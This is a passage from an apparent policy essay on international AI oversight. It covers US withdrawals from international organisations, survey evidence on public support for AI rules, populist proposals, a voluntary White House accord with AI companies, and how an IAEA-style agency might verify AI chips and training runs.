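Because one exit tends to lead to others, a powerful state can also harm an international body by encouraging other countries to leave, even if it is not a member itself. The United States never joined the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes war crimes and genocide, but in July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio began a campaign to pressure its 125 members to leave. By September, five countries had announced withdrawals within a year, according to *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026). Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had decided to leave before the campaign began, but Chad cited a phone call in which an American official asked it to reconsider its membership.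 Washington could put similar pressure on members of an AI agency, for example by making access to American chips or models depend on not belonging to it.

### What American voters think of leaving

Most Americans prefer to stay in international organisations, even flawed ones. Shortly before the 2020 election, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas told respondents that these organisations sometimes fall short and asked whether the United States should leave or remain in them. About 65% preferred to remain and 35% to leave, but only 9% would "definitely withdraw".

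In two conjoint experiments, 1,824 people chose between imaginary presidential candidates for 2028. The candidates varied at random in their policy on leaving imperfect international organisations and in characteristics such as sex, race and experience. Republicans were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who favoured leaving, while Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely and independents 4 to 5. Overall, promising to leave gained a candidate no votes in one experiment and lost votes in the other, but it could still help a politician who first has to win a Republican primary.

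Two further experiments tested whether a justification based on national interest makes people more willing to leave. In 2018, respondents read about an economic organisation in which American efforts to improve the country's trade position had fallen short. Some also read that, according to analysts, the organisation had harmed national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. Support for leaving was 12% among people given none of these reasons and 25% among those given one, and which reason they read made little difference. Party made a much larger difference, with 42% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats in favour of leaving.

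The 2020 version described a presidential candidate who boasted of having taken the country out of NATO, the WTO and the World Meteorological Organization. Approval of the candidate's policies rose by about 6%, mainly among independents, when the description added that these organisations did not advance American interests. Other respondents read a deliberately dull reason instead, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. On three of the four questions, the researchers could not distinguish the effects of the two reasons, so perhaps giving almost any reason makes a decision sound more sensible.

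Respondents heard no counterargument, as in most of the experiments on elite cues. Presidents have often made such appeals. Over the past century, more than 90% of official justifications for American withdrawals and threats to withdraw cited national interests, most often cost, security or sovereignty.

The majority in favor of staying may partly reflect the same attachment to existing arrangements as the Swiss answers, so it is of limited use to an AI agency that does not exist yet. It would help if the United States joined under a sympathetic president and a hostile one later took office.

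### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) accused them of wasting taxpayers' money and promoting "globalist agendas". Trump made the same complaint about AI oversight eight months later.

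Some of the 66 are offices or committees with no separate membership to give up. Under the order, American officials must stop taking part in these and stop funding them, as far as the law allows. The official list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), also has notable omissions.

| Field | On the list | Not on the list |
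|---|---|---|
| Science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and its counterpart for biodiversity | World Meteorological Organization |
| Weapons | UN Register of Conventional Arms | IAEA, Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Communications and cyberspace | Freedom Online Coalition, Global Forum on Cyber Expertise | International Telecommunication Union |
| Trade and transport | UN Conference on Trade and Development | WTO, International Civil Aviation Organization, International Maritime Organization |
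| Law | International Law Commission, Venice Commission | World Intellectual Property Organization |

The United States stayed in the IAEA and the main technical standard-setting bodies. It also stayed in the more consequential bodies that deal with cyberspace, according to The Record's *US announces withdrawal from dozens of international treaties*.

Subject matter explains which bodies the United States left much better than loss of national control does. Many of them work on climate, development or women's rights, all of which the administration opposes or gives low priority. The United States dropped the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which only asks governments to report weapons sales voluntarily, but stayed in the IAEA, which has inspectors. A few choices, such as leaving the International Cotton Advisory Committee, look more like ordinary cost-cutting.

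Rivalry with China appears to have protected some organisations. *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations as Trump further retreats* (Lee and Amiri, 2026) reports that American officials said they wanted more influence over standard-setting at the International Telecommunication Union, the International Maritime Organization and the International Labour Organization, where the two countries compete. The same reasoning could favour an AI body that writes technical standards, since American companies would have to sell products under whatever rules China helped to write. A scientific panel on AI would have less protection because it would resemble the climate panel, which is among the 66 organisations the United States is leaving even though it has no power over any government.

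The bodies on the list were mostly small. The Center for Global Development found that the United States had left 22 of the 160 organisations it funded in 2023, counting its separate exits from the WHO and UNESCO. Those 22 had received about 4% of that funding, or less than 1% without the WHO and UNESCO. Brett Schaefer of the conservative American Enterprise Institute put the share for the 66 bodies at under 3%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026). The estimates may differ because many of the UN offices are funded through the UN's general budget, which makes their share hard to calculate.

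Bodies not on the January list are not necessarily safe. The government was still reviewing other memberships, and Rubio said the listed bodies were "by no means the only offenders", according to Fox News' *Marco Rubio*. In September 2026 the United States also left a European body that monitors efforts against corruption, which only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026). Its members evaluate one another, so it is closer to a system of AI peer review than most of the bodies on the list.

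### The departures from the World Health Organization

Of these departures, the American exit from the WHO was the most expensive for the organisation being left. Trump started the process on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress had reserved the right to leave with a year's notice. The WHO's constitution has no general exit clause, but President Javier Milei's government still announced in February 2025 that Argentina would leave too. It cited disagreements over the handling of COVID-19 and said it would not let an international organisation interfere with Argentina's sovereignty.

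The notice period gave the WHO time to prepare. In May 2025 its members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO originally proposed, and agreed to raise their regular dues by 20%. The WHO shrank but kept working, and its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in the same week as the budget vote.

A year's notice before withdrawal would also help an AI agency. During that year, members should keep paying their dues, sharing incident reports and giving inspectors access to companies. Otherwise a government that wanted to hide something could end inspections and reporting immediately by announcing its departure.

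### How organisations defend themselves

Carnegie and Clark's 2026 book, *Global Governance Under Fire*, describes how international organisations try to survive populist attacks. According to Louis, in *Le populisme à l'assaut de la gouvernance mondiale*, the book finds that the leaders who criticise the IMF most loudly are among the keenest to remain active members, because they benefit from it. An organisation in that position can tolerate insults, and may help such a leader compromise discreetly without losing face at home.

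The IMF's critics may urgently need its money in a crisis. An AI agency would have to offer something equivalent. It could share warnings about newly discovered vulnerabilities with members only, or let models that pass its tests enter every member's market without further testing. The country with the strongest AI companies would probably value market access more than the warnings, since it would usually learn about vulnerabilities first.

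Organisations also look for new supporters. Louis lists partnerships with foundations and private companies among the book's recommended responses because they reduce dependence on particular states. A discussion on the Good Authority podcast covered Canada and China, which have increased their contributions in some areas as American support declined. Both solutions would be awkward for AI oversight. The richest private donors in the field are AI companies and people who made fortunes from them, so their money would invite accusations of regulatory capture. If China replaced American funding, American critics could call the agency a Chinese project, and the United States would find it harder to return. Middle-sized democracies such as Canada and Japan would be better backers if enough of them paid.

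Louis approves of the book's call to make organisations more open and accountable, but points out that it applies one label to very different bodies, some of which are more vulnerable and less legitimate than others. The objection is fair, because what works for a lender may not work for an inspectorate.

### Which organisations survive

International organisations are less permanent than their reputation suggests. In a study of those created since 1815, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) found that more than a third had ceased to exist. Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra (2021) examined 150 international organisations and found that, of the features they tested, only a large secretariat significantly reduced the risk of ceasing to exist. Flexible treaty rules, which governments include to help an organisation adapt to shocks, made no measurable difference.

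A large staff can look for new tasks and new donors when an old supporter leaves. But governments also give more staff to the organisations they value most, so size may partly reflect support that would have kept the organisation alive anyway. A large international secretariat is also what populists dislike about delegation, so giving an AI oversight body a large staff may also attract the attacks that size seems to help organisations survive.

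The departure of one member rarely ends an international organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt any general link between withdrawals and the death of organisations. An earlier version, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, argues that reform is often more likely than collapse, and that an exit can even strengthen an organisation. The risk of collapse grows when a larger share of members leaves in a short period, since this suggests problems that nobody can fix from the inside. The effect of losing a region's dominant power is harder to predict, because the shock may push the remaining members to reform.

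These findings are a weak basis for designing a new institution. Governments tend to create strong organisations, with features such as large secretariats, where they already agree, so copying a survivor's design will not reproduce the agreement behind it. Survival is also a low standard, because survival studies count organisations that achieve little as successes. The political scientist Julia Gray has shown that many economic organisations are "zombies", which continue to hold meetings and employ staff but make little progress towards their goals.

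Most of the organisations in these studies also regulate activities that many countries do. Whaling is closer to frontier AI development, since only a few countries do either on a large scale. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. The commission survived, but its ban on commercial whaling no longer applies to Japan.

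## What voters and populist politicians want done about AI

Large majorities of voters want governments to regulate AI, but they care much less about whether the rules are national or international. A government that refuses international oversight may therefore lose few votes over it, as long as it seems to be doing something about AI at home.

### A seven-country experiment on AI rules

The most detailed evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied at random on three points:

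- whether they aimed to protect people's safety or to promote innovation;
- whether governments or technology firms would write the rules;
- whether the rules would be national or international.

Aiming a proposal at safety rather than innovation made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose it, raising the share who did from about 44% to about 56%. International rules had an advantage of only about 3 points over national ones, and government rules had a similar advantage over company rules. The preference for international rules was 5 points for warfare and about 2 points in the other two areas.

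The averages hide large differences between countries. The table gives each preference in percentage points.

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 5.4 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | −4.0 |

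Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The 95% confidence interval for the American result runs from about −0.9 to 1.7 points, so Americans seem close to indifferent with this wording. Lundgren and Tallberg see a parallel with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position.

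This indifference could help or hurt an international agreement. Americans would choose government-written safety rules in about 60% of comparisons, whether the rules were national or international, according to the study's regression estimates. A president could sign an agreement without offending most voters, but could also refuse one and satisfy them with strict national rules.

Elites were not clearly keener on global AI rules than other people, although populists often describe global rules as an elite project. The researchers compared 1,632 people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 people who had none of these. The first group's preference for international rules was 1.5 points stronger, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.135). Their preference for government over company rules was 8.6 points stronger, and their preference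 for safety was 8.5 points weaker, so a populist could fairly say that well-off people put less weight on safety. These elites were prosperous survey respondents rather than political and business leaders, who have more confidence in international bodies than the public does.

Left–right ideology made little difference either. People who thought their country should cooperate even if it meant giving up some sovereignty favoured international rules. Those who disagreed had almost no preference, so they did not start out opposed to international AI rules.

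The experiment provides less evidence about how voters would view an inspection agency. Respondents read that "international" meant rules agreed by many countries, with no mention of a secretariat, inspectors or majority votes. They also judged AI in ordinary uses and in war, not the training of frontier models.

### Whether people would accept an international body

RAND, an American research organisation, came closer to asking who should be in charge when it surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI at 6 or higher out of 10, and 48% rated it 10.

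The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a particular kind of institution, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Sargent and colleagues take this as a sign of trust in international oversight, but operating an AI system is different from inspecting one. Someone might want several countries to run a powerful AI together, as they run shared physics laboratories, without wanting foreign inspectors at OpenAI. Some respondents may also have taken "multinational partnership" to mean a group of companies.

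The researchers treat an answer of "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally express distrust of everyone on the list, which is the attitude populists appeal to. For each extra point respondents gave to the importance of monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher. Those more worried about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

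In a mid-2024 experiment, *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in six countries, including China and the United States. They varied how many countries would join an AI agreement, who would write it, how members would enforce it and which risks it would cover. People preferred agreements with many members, UN leadership and some form of enforcement. But every proposal was international, so respondents could not choose to keep the rules national.

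The strongest American support for inspections comes from surveys in which people read arguments on both sides. In early 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked people about a treaty on large-scale AI under which an international agency would inspect members' projects. According to Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, 77% wanted the United States to work towards it, including 71% of Republicans, and 81% supported a second treaty that would ban weapons that fire without a human decision and let a UN agency inspect members' weapons.

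The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that support for the weapons treaty had fallen to 74% by August 2025. It fell from 85% to 77% among Democrats but only from 77% to 75% among Republicans, even though Trump had returned to office in between. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the objections convincing, including the warning that restraint could give enemies an advantage, but more found the arguments in favour convincing.

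These results show that support for inspections can survive a fair debate. Real campaigns are seldom fair, and the survey did not attribute the objections to a president many respondents had voted for.

Cooperation had less support in a more recent poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted in June 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, while 8% preferred no regulation. On international coordination, 55% were in favour and 26% against. Among Republicans, 77% chose mandatory standards, but only 49% supported coordinating with allies on standards.

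The 28-point gap among Republicans is at best a rough guide, because the two questions had different formats. The group also chose the wording, and its "no regulation" option was easy to reject because it left users responsible for any illegal activity. Even so, allies are the easiest partners for Republicans to accept, so an agency that employed Chinese officials would probably get less support.

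People can also like the idea of international cooperation but doubt that it will work. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2023, after hearing arguments for each, 41% of US voters preferred international AI regulation and 24% preferred national regulation. It also cites a survey in which 58% of British adults doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety.

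### Opinion after Trump's attacks

American voters still seem to want AI regulated after Trump described AI risk as a hoax and gave his UN speech. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published eight days after the speech, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress were not taking AI risks seriously enough. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported a Harvard/Harris poll in which 74% wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

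None of these figures measures support for a foreign or UN inspector. A voter could support all these proposals and still agree with Trump about globalists.

Support weakens when a question mentions falling behind other countries. In a Politico poll from September, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant losing ground to other countries. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were particularly likely to put the American lead first. An agreement that also restrained China would answer this objection, but strict American rules alone would not.

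Republicans' views of Trump's AI policy were unsettled just before the speech. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Forty percent approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Only 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, so many may not have seen a conflict between his position and their own.

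By November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is a weakness for the president, but voters who want stricter American rules may not want an international agency.

### Why support could fall, and how to find out

Few people have thought about international AI oversight, so polls partly record their first reaction to the question. Most poll questions mention safety but leave out the drawbacks of oversight, such as delayed access to new models or foreign officials having the right to enter American companies.

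A campaign would point out the missing drawbacks and link the agency to things people already have views about, most obviously the UN. In April 2026, 57% of American voters had a favourable opinion of the UN, but 35% thought it opposed American interests (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Voters with no preference between national and international rules have little reason to resist a party leader's choice between them.

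Support might also last, because concern about AI is much more widespread than concern about world trade rules, and people who feel personally threatened may pay less attention to party cues. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky preferred safety rules more strongly than other people did, but differed less from them on international rules. A serious accident could therefore increase demand for strict rules without making people want an international body to enforce them.

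An adequate test of public support would describe a specific body and expose people to the attacks it is likely to face. Researchers could give American respondents a neutral description of an agency that inspects frontier AI companies, including its powers, the delays it might cause and whether China had joined. They would then randomly assign people to read no further message, Trump's "globalist scheme" attack, or the attack followed by a reply from a Republican who supports the agency. Answers from the first group would show whether people support the agency at all, and answers from the other two would show how easily the messages change people's minds.

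The sample would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d in the share who support the agency, each group needs roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where p is the starting level of support and 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. With support near 50% and a drop of 5 points, n is about 1,570. Comparing three messages among Republicans alone would thus take about 4,700 Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's poll had about 339.

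Researchers should question the same people again several weeks later, after they have heard more messages from both sides. They should also ask whether respondents would still support the agency after it ruled against an American company, and whether the issue would affect their vote, because a president has little reason to keep the country in the agency if support for it doesn't change anyone's vote.

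### Populists who want strict limits on AI

While Trump attacks the people who warn about AI, other populists on the left and the right attack the companies that build it.

The most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that show listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

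The libertarian magazine Reason objected in the headline *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The concern is reasonable, because a list broad enough to cover superintelligence before it exists could also cover ordinary systems. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Sanders has kept to the broader demand, and in a Senate speech in early December he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

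Voters share much of the worry behind the bill. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In the AI Policy Institute's poll, people preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. Many people seem to support a ban mainly when the alternative is no regulation.

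The same poll found this pattern for data centres, which have become a local grievance. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% supported a ban on data centres in their area. Support fell to 38% when the alternative came with safety rules and protections for workers.

On the right, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has campaigned against AI companies for years. In July 2025, he and other populist Republicans helped defeat a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill. That October, Bannon signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed.

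Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, another right-wing critic of technology companies, worked with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. Despite their party's usual dislike of regulation, 53% of Republican voters thought in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 7% thought it had done too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026).

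This does not make Bannon or Hawley likely to support an international agency, since someone who distrusts technology companies can distrust international institutions and the Chinese government just as much. In January 2025, Hawley proposed banning trade and joint research in AI with China, which would be hard to reconcile with an agreement that let Chinese and American inspectors work together.

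However, opponents would say that strict limits in the United States alone would hand China the lead. Populists who are serious about restricting AI therefore have a reason to accept some international verification, though they may prefer a deal between two governments to a new organisation.

### The voluntary White House accord

Trump's approach relies on companies' promises. According to EconoTimes, he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. Three days after the UN speech, Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration and its allies were isolated in insisting that AI development accelerate without government ground rules.

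On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass humans. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

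The accord goes further than one would expect from Trump's talk of a hoax, and outside auditors could find problems that a company's own staff missed or kept quiet about. But companies have only promised to meet the December deadline, and missing it would not break the law. The companies also hire the auditors, who may hesitate to risk losing a client. The auditors are due to start a month before the minimum standards are ready.

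Voters would prefer something firmer than the accord. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% wanted government review of the most capable models to be compulsory and 22% wanted it to be voluntary. Sanders, Casar and Hawley have also made much stricter proposals, which would all replace promises with legal duties. The more immediate problem for other governments is that the announced deadlines apply to American companies and the companies' own auditors. A government in Europe or Asia would still depend on Washington or the companies to learn what the auditors found.

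## An inspection agency modelled on the IAEA

The auditors that American companies hire under the White House accord will have no obligations to foreign governments. An international inspectorate would give those governments their own source of information about what happens in American and Chinese data centres. The IAEA, which advocates of an inspectorate usually name as the model, is weaker than the comparison suggests, and its members have deliberately kept it that way.

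### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of declarations, accounting and inspections. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare the agency, which then had 178 member states, with four other security arrangements. Safeguards work in five steps:

1. A government signs a safeguards agreement. Countries without nuclear weapons promise to do so when they join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the agency has no right of entry until they sign.
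2. The government declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and reports later changes.
3. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They weigh material, take samples, and leave cameras and seals to cover the time between visits.
4. If something is wrong, the director general takes it to the 35-member Board. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22.
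5. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless a permanent member vetoes it.

The accounting in the third step is a stock-take:

M = (S + I) − (O + E)

To check for missing nuclear material, IAEA inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find at the end. The difference is called material unaccounted for, and it is rarely zero because every measurement has some error. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. If a plant handled 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg without any theft, so inspectors also need cameras and seals.

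### What the agency cannot compel

The IAEA's accounting covers only the nuclear material a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The agency can ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but it cannot force its way in. North Korea refused one in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

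The agency responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model text that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state then declares much more, including uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can take dust samples that may show traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. Brazil and Egypt have not, and the agency cannot make them do so.

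Inspectors also need to know where to look. In 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and later inspections established a violation. An AI agency would probably depend on whistleblowers in the same way.

The agency also cannot punish anyone. Wasil and colleagues stress that it only supplies information, and the Security Council and individual governments decide whether to act on it. This should reassure people who fear world government, though few campaigns would explain it.

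### How the United States limited what inspectors could see

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require inspections in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers. This exemption worried West Germany and Japan, whose nuclear companies would have to admit inspectors while their American competitors would not. President Lyndon Johnson therefore offered in 1967 to open American nuclear facilities to inspection too, except those with "direct national security significance".

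The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. The United States lists the eligible sites and can remove sites from the list, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. It has usually chosen very few, since checking a power station in a country that openly has nuclear weapons is a poor use of its budget. When the United States brought an Additional Protocol into force in 2009, it kept the same exclusion. The offer made competition fairer but, as expected, revealed almost nothing about American weapons.

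The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches further into private business. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, and any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The US Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and attached 28 conditions. One prohibited sending samples taken in the United States abroad for analysis. Another required a search warrant when a site's owner refused entry, with a stricter standard of evidence for challenge inspections than for routine ones. Senators removed a harsher condition that would have barred inspectors from certain countries. The 1998 law implementing the convention let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

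These limits weakened the convention on paper. Inspectors who cannot take samples out of the country they are inspecting must rely on a laboratory there, and other members can claim the same privileges. The limits' practical effect is hard to judge because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. But the Senate might not have approved the convention without the limits.

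### Why Britain left one nuclear inspectorate and kept the other

Until Brexit, two inspectorates, Euratom and the IAEA, checked Britain's civil nuclear material. Euratom is supranational and has powers the IAEA lacks. It formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil programmes, the European Commission can take nuclear material away from a company that breaks the rules, and disputes go to the EU's court.

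In March 2017 the British government gave notice that it would leave Euratom together with the EU, citing the legal ties between the two. Hardly anyone objected to the IAEA's inspectors, and in June 2018 the government signed a new safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol directly with the IAEA. Both took effect when Britain's transition out of the EU ended. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation took over the national accounting and inspections.

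The British case shows that an inspectorate can survive a campaign against foreign control if it has no direct power over companies and trade depends on it. Britain had a commercial reason to keep the IAEA, because suppliers such as the United States, Canada and Australia wanted international safeguards before they would continue trading. Access to advanced chips could give countries a similar reason to accept an AI inspectorate. The case does not quite show that voters tolerate inspectors but not courts, because the ballot paper did not mention Euratom, and Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Leave campaign, publicly attacked the decision to quit it.

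### Iran's suspension of cooperation

In Iran, inspectors found a violation and later lost their access. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Years of sanctions led to the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's programme and allowed unusually thorough inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Trump administration argued that the deal restricted too little and ignored Iran's missiles and regional conflicts, while other critics doubted that inspectors could detect secret work. As American sanctions returned, Iran cut its cooperation. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and barred several experienced inspectors in 2023.

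On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran's parliament then voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA and to require approval from the country's Supreme National Security Council for any new inspection. The president put the law into effect on 2 July, and the inspectors left within days.

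In September, Iran agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections. European governments restored UN sanctions later that month. Iran cancelled the agreement in November, after the Board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium. Inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites by then, but not to the bombed enrichment plants. They could no longer verify where about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium was, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. A second war followed in 2026.

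Iran did all this in 2025 while remaining a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a rule requiring notice before withdrawal would not have helped. The timing of the attack also damaged the agency, because Iranian officials accused it of preparing the ground for the attack. Iranians could easily believe this whether or not inspectors' information had helped the attackers. A register of the world's most important data centres would raise the same suspicion, since it would also serve as a list of targets.

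### What an AI agency would count

Most proposals for AI inspection start with computing hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three firms worldwide, whereas each nuclear-related good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

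Members of an AI agency would declare three things:

- chips, including who made them, who owns them and where they are;
- data centres, including their capacity and records of how much of it is in use;
- large training runs, before they start, with an estimate of the computation involved.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. When Belfield wrote, governments were settling on 10²⁶ FLOP as the size at which a run should get extra scrutiny.

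Inspectors could be the agency's own staff, officials from rival countries or national auditors under the agency's supervision. They would not need to watch every chip. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a timed mathematical puzzle to chips chosen at random, and a chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared work. Suppose that 1% of the listed chips are doing such work and that the test always exposes them. The chance of catching at least one in n checks is

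P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

which reaches about 95% at 300 checks, however large the data centre. But the method works only for chips on the list. A chip that a government never declared has no chance of being picked, so an AI agency would have the problem that the IAEA had in Iraq.

### Why software is harder to verify

Nuclear material accounting works because removing uranium leaves less of it behind. A trained model is a file of numbers that can be copied without changing the original, so a stock-take would not reveal that someone had stolen a copy. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, an agency would also have to control the computers that run it, which is a much bigger job than monitoring the few that can train it.

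AI data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what they are being used for. Belfield calls the infrastructure of frontier AI huge and visible, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a company report from June 2026, describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Both descriptions are fair, because a satellite can spot a data centre by its size and power lines, but the building looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

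On-site inspections can expose trade secrets. An inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to build a bomb, but checking a training run may require reading the code and data that a company most wants to protect. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it worried about proprietary information, and its AI companies are worth far more than its biotechnology companies were then.

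A limit on computation also gets weaker with time. Researchers estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, one of the same ability would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. By contrast, the amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb has changed little since the 1940s.

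Verification tools are under development. amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that they would let the two countries slow AI development without naively trusting each other. However, many of the remote methods are at an early stage, so the first inspectors would probably need to examine the machines in person.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI's aims became more ambitious during 2026. In February, Sam Altman said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that in May Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, suggested a US-led body that included China, perhaps built by linking national AI institutes. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and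 Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. By 30 November the company was asking laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

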